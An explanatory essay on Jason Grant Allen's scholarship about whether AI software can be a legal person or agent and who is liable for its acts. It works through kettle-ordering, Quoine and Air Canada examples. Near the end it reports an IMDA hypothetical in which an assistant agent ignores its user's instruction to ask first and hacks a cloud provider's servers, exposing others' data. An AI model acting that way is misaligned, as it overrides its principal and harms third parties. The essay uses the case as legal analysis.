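# Jason Grant Allen on legal personhood and liability for AI systems

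## Jason Grant Allen's work and the legal terms it uses

Jason Grant Allen is an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University. He writes on digital assets, artificial intelligence and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed steps automatically, usually on a blockchain. Much of this work concerns software that acts with legal effect. A program may place an order, move money or reject an insurance claim without a human reviewing the step first, and a court may later have to decide whose act it was and who is liable for any loss. Lawyers have mostly dealt with such cases by looking for a person behind the program. A more radical approach is to make the program itself a legal person, much as legislatures did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous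 robots.

Allen trained in both German law and the common law, the largely judge-made tradition of England and its former colonies. He studied law and German at the University of Tasmania, took a master's degree at Augsburg with a thesis comparing bondholders' rights in Germany, the United States and Australia, and wrote a doctorate on judicial review at Cambridge. According to his curriculum vitae, Singapore Management University's *Jason Grant Allen* (2025), he then spent a year as judicial assistant to Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales at the time, and held research posts in Berlin before joining the university in 2022. He has directed its Centre for Digital Law since 2024. An older version, Singapore Management University's *Curriculum Vitae*, also lists a half-time partnership in a digital law firm and, from 2020, membership of an expert working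 group on AI and automation in contracting at UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model statutes for states to enact. UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but the text was negotiated in a working group and in the Commission, so it is not evidence of Allen's own views.

### The writings

Five of his works bear directly on software, agency and liability:

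- "Wrapped and Stacked" (2018), an article in the *European Review of Contract Law* on smart contracts and the way formal languages, such as program code, interact with natural ones.
- "Bodies Without Organs" (2021), an article in the *Stanford Journal of Blockchain Law & Policy* on the law and economics of decentralised governance.
- "Agency and Liability" (2022), a chapter of 17 pages in *Artificial Intelligence: Law and Regulation*, a handbook that the London lawyer Charles Kerrigan edited.
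- "Abracadabra: Law, Language and Agency in the Digital Society", an article for the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law* on how code can have legal effect.
- "When Code Creates" (2024), a report on AI and intellectual property that Allen wrote with four co-authors for the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore and his own university's Centre for AI & Data Governance.

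The handbook chapter looks like the central text, and it is the hardest to obtain. It is chapter 9 in the first edition of Edward Elgar Publishing's *Artificial Intelligence*. Allen revised it with Florian Gamper for the second edition, Kerrigan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out as an e-book in January 2026. There it is chapter 12, about 25 pages long, with its title reversed to "Liability and agency". No open copy of either version has been found, so readers have to piece together Allen's views on agency and liability from his other writings.

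Allen took a draft of "Abracadabra" to a seminar in November 2021 at COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation. His CV lists the talk as "Abracadabra!", while the programme, COHUBICOL (2021), lists it as "Doing Things With Algorithms", with the same subtitle. The organisers shared the drafts only with participants but published his abstract, which approaches computer code through the anthropology of magic, the idea that someone can change the world by speaking the right words. His staff profile, Singapore Management University's *Jason Grant Allen*, still listed the article as forthcoming in June 2026.

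Some technical terms in this field can be mistaken for legal ones. In *Smart Legal Contracts*, slides for a 2023 seminar with the Law Society of Tasmania, Allen (2023) called smart contracts "neither smart, nor contracts" and proposed calling them "transactional scripts" instead. He added that such scripts can still form part of a real contract, by expressing some of its terms or by performing them. "Agent" can cause similar confusion, because programmers use it for software that pursues a task with some independence, while lawyers use it for someone with a particular kind of authority.

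### A program that orders too much

Suppose a shop that sells kettles lets a purchasing program reorder stock. The shop needs ten kettles, but the program orders a thousand from the wholesaler at $20 each. Nobody at the shop sees the order until the lorry arrives, and the shop now has an invoice for $20,000 instead of the $200 it meant to spend.

A *legal person* is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued. The shopkeeper is one. If the shop belongs to a company, the company is one too, and the company owes the $20,000, even though it has no body or mind. Lawyers call a legal person that is not a human being a *juristic person*. Because they are used to such persons, the idea of personhood for software is less strange to them than it sounds. Turner explains in *Robot Rules* that giving an AI system legal personality would mean giving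 it a bundle of rights and obligations, not treating it as human. Chesterman (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that the arguments for doing so typically rest on usefulness and on the comparison with corporations.

A *legal agent* is someone with authority to bind another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. If the shop had employed a human buyer with authority to order kettles, her signature would have bound the shop and not herself. She is also a person in her own right, so if she exceeds her authority and the shop is not bound, English law lets the wholesaler sue her for having claimed a power she lacked. With the purchasing program, the wholesaler has no second defendant of this kind. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agency as a relation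 in which one legal person acts for another. It adds that AI agents are not legal persons, so on that description the purchasing program is not a legal agent, even if its makers call it an agent.

*Attribution* is the legal rule by which an act, or a state of mind, counts as that of a particular person. Companies depend on it because they can act only through others. States of mind are harder to attribute than acts. If the wholesaler's side is automated as well, and its program accepts the order for a thousand kettles at three in the morning, it is hard to say whether the wholesaler knew that the order was a mistake. IMDA recounts a similar Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update its security credentials and lost its feed of market prices, and a trading firm's algorithm sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted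 the trades undone, arguing that the trading firm had known of the error. The majority of the court looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the trades binding. That reasoning concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and it is an open question whether it extends to systems built on language models.

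*Vicarious liability* is one person's liability for a wrong committed by another, such as an employer's liability for a wrong committed by an employee. If the shop's storeman carelessly drops a pallet on the wholesaler's driver while unloading boxes, the shop has to compensate the driver even if it chose and trained the storeman well. This differs from attribution because the storeman's carelessness remains his own wrong, whereas the order for kettles counts as the shop's own act. Vicarious liability also requires a wrongdoer other than the person held liable, and it is not obvious that a program which is not a legal person can commit a wrong.

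### Whether the order binds the shop

The first question about the mistaken order is whether the wholesaler can hold the shop to the contract. The Model Law, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators, offers an answer, though it binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under article 5, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Under article 7, if the shop and the wholesaler have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated message is, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, here the shop, which cannot avoid this attribution merely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

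Article 8, which states may leave out, softens this. The wholesaler may not rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected the program to place it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. So the answer can depend on facts unrelated to the program. A wholesaler that has sent this shop ten kettles a month for six years ought to question an order for a thousand, but one dealing with a new customer in a trade where such orders are routine has no reason to. If the program had already made the same error twice and the shop had kept using it, the shop would struggle to show that it could not have expected a third, however suspicious the order looked to the wholesaler.

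### Who ends up paying

If the order is binding, the shop owes the wholesaler $20,000. If it keeps ten kettles and sells the other 990 to a discounter at $12 each, it gets back $11,880 of the $19,800 it paid for them and loses $7,920, not counting storage and everyone's time. The contract with the wholesaler initially puts that loss on the shop, but it does not settle whether the shop can pass the loss on, for example to the firm that wrote the program or the one that installed it. Article 7 leaves the further consequences of attribution to other rules of law.

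Several bodies of law may apply. In *Responsibility for AI*, another chapter of *Robot Rules*, Turner lists negligence, product liability, vicarious liability, contract, insurance, no-fault compensation schemes and criminal law, and finds difficulties in applying each to systems that act unforeseeably. In the kettle case, the most likely place to find an answer is the software licence, which may guarantee that the program will respect an order limit or may disclaim all liability. The shop could also have protected itself in its terms with the wholesaler. In a very similar example from IMDA, a company whose AI agents buy goods, and whose staff review the purchases only once a week, might negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. A small shop may not have the bargaining power to get such a clause.

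Even if the order turns out not to be binding, the wholesaler has already packed a thousand kettles and paid for a lorry, and someone has to bear that loss. Whether there is a contract and who pays are therefore separate questions, although a contract, if there is one, will often largely determine who pays.

### Whether the program could owe the money

As the law stands, the wholesaler could not send its invoice to the program. According to a chapter on agency in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an AI agent "cannot be sued in court and it has no patrimony", patrimony being the civil law term for a person's assets and debts taken together. A legislature could allow the program to be sued by making it a juristic person, but a judgment against it would not be worth having unless the program had money of its own. Turner includes the ability to hold assets among the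 useful features of such a regime, along with some means of identifying or registering the AI system.

The program chose the quantity and its message formed the contract, but it does not need legal standing of its own unless it has to take the human buyer's role as a legal agent. According to the same Cambridge chapter, there is no declaration of intent without legal personality, and agency law does not apply without a declaration of intent. On those premises, explaining the kettle order through agency law does seem to require a program that is a person. But the chapter also concludes that agency law creates more problems than it solves for transactions of this kind, and a contract does not need an agent, since people can use tools to make contracts in their own names.

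The *instrumentality approach* treats the program as one of those tools, so what the software does counts as the act of the person who uses it. *Agency Law and AI* (2024) defends this approach because it places the duties on the human developers and operators, and argues that it can resolve many of the disputes over both contracts and liability. The Model Law reaches the same result for contracts through attribution. According to the guide, its drafters avoided calling the systems "autonomous" or their output a "decision" because either word might imply that the software has a will of its own. Under such a rule, the shop, not the program, owes $20,000 for the kettles.

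Personhood would complicate the kettle order. At present, the shop is the only possible buyer. If the program could own property and owe debts, the wholesaler would first have to find out whether the program was buying for the shop or for itself.

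## How software can enter into contracts and perform other legal acts

Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" makes a promise by saying the words, rather than describing one that already exists. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin built a theory on cases like this, which philosophers now call *speech acts*. Much of a lawyer's work consists of speech acts such as "I accept your offer", "I resign" and "I hereby give notice", each of which changes what people owe one another.

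Speech acts can also misfire. They work only if a convention gives the words their effect and the right person says them in the right circumstances. A passer-by cannot marry two strangers at a bus stop by pronouncing them married. This matters for software, which can produce any string of words. Turnbull (2024), in *Law, Language, and Authority*, sees a long-standing interest in having machines do things with language that people would otherwise do themselves.

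### Documentary acts and automated acts in the law

The title of Allen's 2021 seminar paper, "Doing Things With Algorithms", echoes Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*. In the COHUBICOL abstract, he proposes the *documentary act*, a category analogous to the speech act, for things that people do by means of documents. He doesn't list examples there, but signing a deed and entering a name in a land register would fit. Unlike speech, documents last and reach people who never met the author, and some take effect without the author being awake or even alive, as a will does.

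An *act in the law*, such as making an offer, changes legal relations because the person doing it intends it to. Breaking a neighbour's window doesn't qualify, because the duty to pay for it arises whatever the culprit intended. In an *automated act-in-the-law*, a program carries out the step that has the legal effect. The kettle shop's purchasing program did so when it filled in a quantity and sent the order, whereas somebody would have had to post a paper order form. Allen calls documents of the newer kind "dynamic" and writes that they "appear, at least, to perform acts in the world".

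Allen approaches legal acts through the idea of magic. He starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology will look like magic, and adds that our grandparents could have made sense of many everyday technologies only as supernatural. He thinks that asking what magic does, and how, may teach us something about both law and digital technology, though he does not think computers are magical. He applies this to public law as well as private dealings.

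The comparison between code and a spell fits the computer better than the law. A spell is supposed to change the world directly if the words are right, whether or not anyone else agrees. Code works this way on a computer, where an instruction to transfer a coin moves the coin only if the instruction is typed correctly. But a promise binds only because other people, and eventually a court, treat it as binding. A thief who transfers a coin with a stolen password does not become its owner, even if the instruction was correct.

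Allen ends the abstract by calling for a better understanding of documents and documentary acts, and a better way to model the "deontic and capacitative logic" behind automated acts in the law. Deontic logic deals with duties, permissions and prohibitions, while the capacitative part concerns powers, meaning who can change legal relations and how.

This difference is easy to miss in code. Suppose the kettle shop sets a limit of fifty kettles per order. If the limit only forbids a human buyer from ordering more, her order for a thousand may still bind the shop, though she will have to answer to her employer. If it limits her power to bind the shop, and the wholesaler knows this, the shop owes nothing. In the purchasing program, the limit is a line of code meant to stop larger orders from going out. If it fails, a court will want to know whether the shop had restricted the program's power to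 bind it or had only given an internal instruction, and "maximum 50" in the code does not show which.

It is hard to tell how far Allen has developed this idea since 2021. He had already used the title "Abracadabra!" for a talk in 2019, and his forthcoming article has the same title. Its subtitle is that of the seminar paper, with "Digital Society" replacing "Digital Real". Until the article appears, the seminar abstract is the fullest openly available statement of the idea, and in it Allen identifies the two needs but does not meet them.

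Not everyone accepts that code can perform such acts. In *Anticipating legal protection under data- and code-driven normativity*, on the website of the project that hosted the seminar, van den Hoven argues that code cannot do things with words as natural language can. She relies on Austin's distinction between *illocutionary* force, which is what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or forbidding, and *perlocutionary* force, which is the effect the words have on somebody, such as persuading or frightening them. She places law in the first category and the force of technology in the second. Similarly, a locked gate keeps people out without forbidding anything.

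Her objection is a good one against the idea that a program itself makes promises, but it is weaker against the idea that people make promises through programs. A shop that sets up a purchasing program has adopted the program's messages in advance, much as someone who signs a printed form adopts words that someone else wrote. Van den Hoven also treats legal effect as a matter of attribution, which is compatible with this reply.

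### Code as one layer of a contract

In *Wrapped and Stacked*, a chapter that builds on his 2018 article, Allen (2022) treats smart contracts as documents too. He observes that a smart contract without accompanying text purports to record promises in a language that people can understand and machines can ultimately execute. He thinks this move into formal language matters as much as the automation of performance, and perhaps more.

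Most smart contracts, however, will sit within a conventional written contract, and both will sit within a national legal system. Allen calls this combination a "contract stack", borrowing a term from computer science. Its layers include what the parties say in natural and formal languages, legal rules that apply by default or cannot be excluded, and, increasingly, "encoded" elements that a computer can process. In his 2023 slides, Allen also includes the parties' spoken assurances in the stack, and he recommends thinking of a "smart clause" instead of a smart contract.

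The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, uses categories consistent with this account. A JD Supra summary lists them as natural-language contracts with some automated performance, contracts wholly in code, and hybrids. *Smart Contracts* (Castle, 2022) reports that the Commission found the common law ready, or at least flexible enough, to deal with them.

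A bug from 2019, described in *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020), illustrates why the layers matter. Users of Edgeware, a blockchain platform, could lock up cryptocurrency for a time in return for a say in governing the platform later. A program called Lockdrop took the deposits, which had reached nearly $300 million by July 2019. It checked that the balance at each new locking address exactly equalled the sum the user had just sent. Anyone could have permanently frozen the process by sending a tiny amount to the next address in advance. If that address already held 0.01 units and a user sent 5, the balance would be 5.01 and the check would fail. Someone spotted the error before it did any harm.

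Edgeware's white paper, a self-published document of untested legal effect, promised users "downside protection" in case of a malicious attack, but the code provided none. If the deposits had frozen, a court would have had to decide whether the agreement consisted of the white paper, the code or some combination of them, and even a careful reading of the code would not have settled that.

Cohney and Hoffman reject the view, found in some of the literature, that code leaves no room for interpretation. They cite the law professor James Grimmelmann, who points out that the meaning of any one program depends on prior agreement about how to interpret a larger class of programs. They believe contract law can handle buggy code, though there was no body of cases on it when they wrote. The losers from coding errors had often paid the winners to undo the transaction. Their article also introduces "transactional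 script", the term Allen later recommended in place of "smart contract". They use it narrowly, for software that stays on a public blockchain and changes a shared ledger when it runs as part of an exchange.

In the slides Allen gives another reason why code is unlikely to express a whole contract, which is that meaning depends partly on context. Linguists separate syntax (grammar) and semantics (the meaning of words) from *pragmatics*, which is what people mean in context. "I'm gonna kill you" is harmless in a game but a threat in a fight. English courts read contracts in context, and Allen quotes a 1997 judgment in which Lord Hoffmann accepted that the background may show that the parties used the wrong words. Some vagueness is also useful, since a phrase like "reasonable delay" means the parties don't have to foresee every cause of lateness.

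Allen added that computers were bad at pragmatics and that this would be hard to fix. Language models have become much better at reading context since he made this point in April 2023, but an ordinary transactional script contains no such model and will execute its words exactly as written, even if the words are wrong.

### "Agentive" algorithms

On 11 October 2019, Allen presented a paper, "'Smart Contracts' as Agentive Algorithms", at the University of Pennsylvania. His Singapore Management University CV lists it as a presentation but not as a publication. Three days earlier, he had given a closely related talk in Berlin. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's abstract, *Abracadabra! Law, Language, and Agency in Virtual Worlds* (2019), the talk explored the "agentive nature" of smart contracts that people use to organise a joint undertaking. Such an undertaking, a decentralised autonomous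 organisation (DAO), would be a "body" capable of acting collectively without human organs.

"Agentive" here seems to mean that people's relations with one another depend on what the scripts do. That does not make a script a legal agent or a legal person. In the abstract, the entity that can act is the collective undertaking, which the smart contracts help to constitute.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

Allen's slides cite *Quoine v B2C2* as an example of automated contract formation. According to Castle's summary, one party's program offered to sell cryptocurrency and the other party's program automatically accepted. Allen mentions the case in connection with blockchain, but the exchange matched the trades on its own platform. Cohney and Hoffman instead discuss the case under the heading "non-public scripts".

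The trading firm, B2C2, ran a program that quoted prices on Quoine's exchange. The program normally based its prices on other people's orders, but the programmer had set a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether in case there were too few orders. On 19 April 2017 the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. Quoine's own program, which usually supplied most of the orders on the exchange, had stopped working after the failure to update its credentials, so B2C2's program used the fallback price. Meanwhile, the exchange's software had treated two customers who traded on credit as short of collateral and was buying Ether on their behalf at whatever price was available. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 Bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

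Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's defence rested on the two customers' mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a term can make a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

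The majority of the Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. It took into account anything he learned before the contract was made. He had chosen the price of 10 Bitcoin mainly as a safeguard, and Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered the mistake obvious and would have allowed the trades to be reversed.

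The majority's test suits a program in which somebody wrote the relevant line of code, because a lawyer can ask the programmer why he wrote 10 and not 1. A learning system may contain no such line, because its prices result from training on a lot of data. One firm may have trained it, another adapted it and a third told it what to sell. Each may know something relevant, but it is possible that none of them foresaw the offer. If the system keeps learning after its release, what its developers knew when they built it becomes a poor guide to what it later does.

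Suppose a trading firm tells an AI agent built on a language model to get the best price for some Ether. Overnight, the agent finds the order book nearly empty, records in its log that the exchange has probably broken down, and offers to sell at 10 Bitcoin anyway. Nobody at the firm reads the log until morning. Under the majority's test, the buyer will struggle to undo the trade, since no human knew of the mistake or planned to profit from one. Mance's approach would let the court ask what a trader would have concluded from the same facts. The court would not need to find a programmer who knew of the mistake, but the trade would be less certain for everyone who relied on it.

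### The UNCITRAL rule and Allen's part in it

By default, the UNCITRAL Model Law attributes an automated action to the person using the system, as with the kettle order. This determines whose offer it was, as easily for a learning system as for a simple one, but not what the user knew. On facts like those in *Quoine*, the optional article 8 on unexpected actions would give the buyers a better argument than the majority's test did, since a price so far above the market rate is hard to regard as expected. The Model Law also accepts terms written in computer code, so a contract does not fail merely because one layer of the stack is a program.

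Allen's documented part in the preparatory work is small. He belonged to the expert group, in 2020 only according to his 2025 CV from Singapore Management University. He also spoke on "Forming and Performing Contracts in the Age of Automation" at an UNCITRAL event on 17 January 2023, while the text was still under negotiation. Neither of his two CVs lists any drafting work on the Model Law.

### Whether the software has to be a legal person

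Documents have changed legal relations for centuries without being treated as legal persons. A deed must be made by someone with the power to make it, and an automated order can meet the same requirement because the shop that set up the program has that power. The instrumentality approach leads to the same result. Nothing in Allen's published abstracts on documentary acts or the contract stack requires the program to have its own rights or duties.

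Knowledge is a harder test, because the agent in the trading example had recorded a fact that no human at the firm knew. A legislature could make the agent a legal person and attribute the knowledge to it, or attribute the knowledge directly to the trading firm. Either way, it would first have to decide which of the agent's records count as knowledge. If it chose the firm, the buyer would have a case against a company with assets, and the agent would not need to be a party.

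A program's act can be attributed only if there is someone to attribute it to. If a program on a public blockchain keeps trading after its developers have left, and nobody can be shown to be using it, the Model Law's default rule does not identify a party to the contract.

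## Who is liable when an AI system causes loss

If the law attributes a program's messages to the person using it, a court can tell who is party to a contract the program made. But software can also harm people who have no contract with anyone behind it, for instance when an AI agent wipes a stranger's records. The stranger needs a legal ground for a claim against a particular party, which could be the system's developer, the business that deployed it or the person using it.

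Allen's chapter in Kerrigan's handbook discusses who is liable when an AI system causes loss. According to Amber Kennedy Madole's review of the first edition, the chapter belongs to a part on how existing legal categories apply to AI, with examples from English and EU law. Kerrigan added chapters on generative AI and the EU's AI Act to the second edition. Two other law professors, Daniel Seng and Tan Cheng Han, make a full argument on the same questions, and a Canadian dispute over a plane ticket is a convenient case for testing their argument.

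### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's reply had included a link to another page of the website, which stated the correct rule.

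Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In February 2024 he ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

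Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit a wrong, because the airline was the careless party. The case was also easy because a single company ran the website and dealt directly with the customer, and because wrong answers are an obvious risk with a chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

### Software as the user's tool

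The ruling fits the instrumentality approach, which Seng and Tan defended in detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (2021). They wrote the paper for the Cambridge handbook in which *Agency Law and AI* appeared three years later. They argue mainly against Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who had proposed that software could be a legal agent without being a legal person.

Chopra and White rely on an old rule that a child can make a contract that binds her parent even though she cannot bind herself. The rule suggests that an agent needs very little legal capacity. Seng and Tan reply that the child must still understand enough to consent to the role and to do what it requires. They cite an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, in which a parent lets a child shop online. The child can be the parent's agent, but the computer cannot, because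 it is not a person. Seng and Tan also argue that companies and ships do not support Chopra and White's case, because there are people behind both.

They also ask who would pay if a software agent exceeded its authority, since the other party could not sue it as it could a human buyer. If the software's owner had to pay in its place, the owner would be both agent and principal. If the developer had to pay, developers would in effect become their customers' agents. Software may also consist of several smaller programs, which makes it hard to tell where one agent ends and the next begins.

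A user can be bound without any agent. Suppose a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop, on the understanding that he will pay later. He owes for the beer, though nobody would call the dog his legal agent. He bought it through the dog, whereas an agent would have bought it on his behalf. Courts have long treated machines in the same way. An American court held in 1933 that a coin-operated gas meter could complete a sale with no human involved. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court found that a customer had a contract with the garage owner when a machine at the entrance issued a ticket. In Singapore, a court found that contracts were formed when a website accepted orders for laser printers at far too low a price, but it then undid them because of the mistake.

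Seng and Tan apply negligence to wrongs outside contract. If the software is a tool, the user cannot be vicariously liable for it, because there is no second wrongdoer. The user is instead liable for its own failure to take care in choosing, testing, operating and monitoring the tool.

This makes the approach stricter in contract than in negligence. The kettle shop may have to pay for a thousand kettles even if it chose its purchasing program carefully. But if the shop replaces its storeman with a robot, and the robot drops a pallet on the wholesaler's driver, the driver has to show that the shop itself was careless. The shop would have been vicariously liable for the storeman, but it is not vicariously liable for the robot.

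Seng and Tan answer that a claimant would have to prove fault in the software under either theory. That is true, but a shop that bought a reputable robot and serviced it on time may not have been careless, even if the robot was faulty. They point to one stricter rule, the *non-delegable duty*. Under this rule, someone with custody of a vulnerable person, such as a school with a pupil, can be liable for the carelessness of a contractor it uses to carry out the task. The rule might help a pupil but would not normally help a delivery driver.

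### Whether an unpredictable system can be a tool

A tool such as a hammer does what its user makes it do. David Vladeck argues in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that fully autonomous machines will not be tools in this sense, because they will act without direct instructions, on information they have gathered themselves. If so, it seems artificial to call their acts the user's own.

Seng and Tan reply that people still set a system's goals and the limits on its behaviour, however odd that behaviour looks. They give two examples. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was destroyed, at a cost of about $370 million. The cause was at first unknown, but investigators traced it to a simple software bug. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake and later called brilliant.

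The rocket is a poor example because an engineer could find the cause of its failure in the code and correct it. AlphaGo is a better one because nobody had programmed that move. But it shows only that humans chose the goal of winning at Go, not that they could have foreseen how the program would pursue it. A surprising move in Go also cannot cost a bystander any money.

Part of the reply is also out of date. In 2021 Seng and Tan called every existing system "Weak AI", meaning software that cannot handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. They therefore concluded that the law need not address legal agency until somebody demonstrates "Strong AI". Companies now sell agents that can plan and carry out a wide range of tasks on a user's computer. In 1999 the drafters of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had called an electronic agent a tool with no will of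 its own, but added that courts might read the definition differently if programs came to learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions.

Seng and Tan's example of a dog provides a better answer than their example of a rocket. A dog has desires, learns from experience and may ignore its training, yet its owner can still buy beer through it. So a thing can be unpredictable and still be somebody's instrument in law. It must lack legal personality, and AI systems still lack it, however capable they have become.

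Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer another theory for holding a human liable. They treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and borrow partly from agency law to attribute the systems' conduct to human principals. They argue that where a rule requires intent, courts have always inferred it, imputed it and sometimes invented it to decide who should bear a risk, rather than simply reporting what was in somebody's mind. Both theories would defeat Air Canada's argument, but they differ on whether "agent" is a useful word for the software. In July 2026 the law firm Jones Walker discussed Gervais and Nay's paper in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which asks whether a company can escape responsibility by pointing to its system's autonomy.

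Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that unpredictability is so novel. He criticises scholars who assume that AI is uniquely disruptive and conclude from its opacity that existing liability rules must fail. He asks which rules would most benefit society and finds that AI mostly fits the traditional ones. Unpredictability is still a problem for anyone suing in negligence, because a defendant is liable only for kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

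### Developer, deployer and user

Calling software a tool does not show whose tool it is when several firms had a hand in it. Chopra and White discuss a bidding program on eBay and distinguish three kinds of error, which the kettle shop could also run into:

- A *specification error*: the shop tells the program to order 1,000 kettles when it means 10.
- An *induction error*: the program follows its rules but makes a purchase to which the shop would have objected.
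- A *malfunction*: the shop sets a limit of fifty and the program ignores it.

Chopra and White object that if the program is merely the user's tool, the user bears the loss from all three kinds of error. Seng and Tan think this objection overlooks the other programs involved. In an eBay auction, the seller, the bidder and eBay each have a program. A seller who misdescribes the goods bears the resulting loss, as does a bidder who enters the wrong maximum. eBay bears the loss from malfunctions, since it built and runs the whole system.

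This works well for eBay because one company controls all the software. It is harder to apply to a shop whose purchasing program comes from one firm, runs on a language model from a second and places orders through a browser tool from a third. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the software at fault had a single operator. Seng and Tan suggest that if Quoine had let the disastrous trades stand, customers who lost money on them could have sued it in negligence for misconfiguring its platform.

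IMDA addressed the harder situation in its May 2026 discussion paper on AI agents. The paper drew on a working group of lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Tan and two of Allen's colleagues at Singapore Management University were members, but Allen was not, so the paper is not evidence of his opinions.

Most of the group thought the common law could deal with many cases if courts adapted it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, takes a similar view of English law. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects judges to extend existing doctrines step by step, by analogy.

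Contract is the most convenient of these doctrines for businesses, since it lets them divide the risks before anything goes wrong. But people outside a contract usually can't rely on it. Each firm in the chain can also disclaim responsibility and pass the risk down until it reaches a consumer, who can't pass it on. Singapore limits some of these disclaimers by statute, and the group left open how much further the limits should go.

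Product liability would help consumers more, because a claimant has to prove only a defect, not carelessness. But Singapore has it only in narrow areas, such as goods that breach safety standards, and not for losses from AI. The group briefly considered whether, under agency law, a deployer might be responsible for an agent's actions because it had authorised them, then moved on to contract and negligence.

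### An agent that breaks into a server

To test negligence, the group imagined a user called Alice with a personal assistant agent from a company, Y. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The details it needs are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent has noted that it would normally consult Alice about such a step, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

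Z and its customers would first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. Harm to them was foreseeable in a general way, but Y had no dealings with the customers and perhaps none with Z. If Y owes them a duty, it would seem to owe one to everyone, and courts are reluctant to impose a duty that broad. One answer is that firms that release a product for large-scale use, and routinely patch its security holes, should have possible victims in mind.

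They would then have to show that someone failed to do what they should have done. The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. Y should have tested the agent and given Alice a way to approve its actions. The browser tool worked as its maker intended, carrying out the clicks the model generated. Alice had given a sensible warning, and the group suggested judging someone like her by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but there would be little point in using it to book the class if she had to supervise every step.

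Even a careless defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but the precise way the harm came about need not have been foreseeable. A firm with a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades. Some members thought this distinction would resolve many cases where an agent causes harm in an unexpected way. It is less certain to help Z, because hacking is far out of proportion to booking a class.

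Other members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so their unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. Taken that far, the argument would make a developer liable for almost anything, because foreseeability would no longer exclude any loss. However, the group recognised that a claimant would still have to name a particular type of harm.

Everyone involved may well have taken reasonable care. If so, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and its customers, who had no say in Alice's choice of assistant.

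### Where proof fails

Suppose instead that somebody was careless. Z must still prove that the carelessness caused the break-in, but the agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together. An expert can examine ordinary code if the developer hands it over. The learned parts are harder to assess because nobody can say in general how many examples are enough to train a model properly, how varied they must be or how to check that all the labels were right. Some members concluded that it could be nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong. Others thought this was an ordinary problem of evidence that courts could manage.

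A court could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence of causation, much as it might use a witness's account of his own motives, but it would be rash to rely on that reasoning alone. A language model generates such explanations as text, and they may omit or misstate what actually produced the action. If the agent's explanation is accurate, a stronger warning from Alice would probably have changed nothing, since the agent had already disregarded the one she gave.

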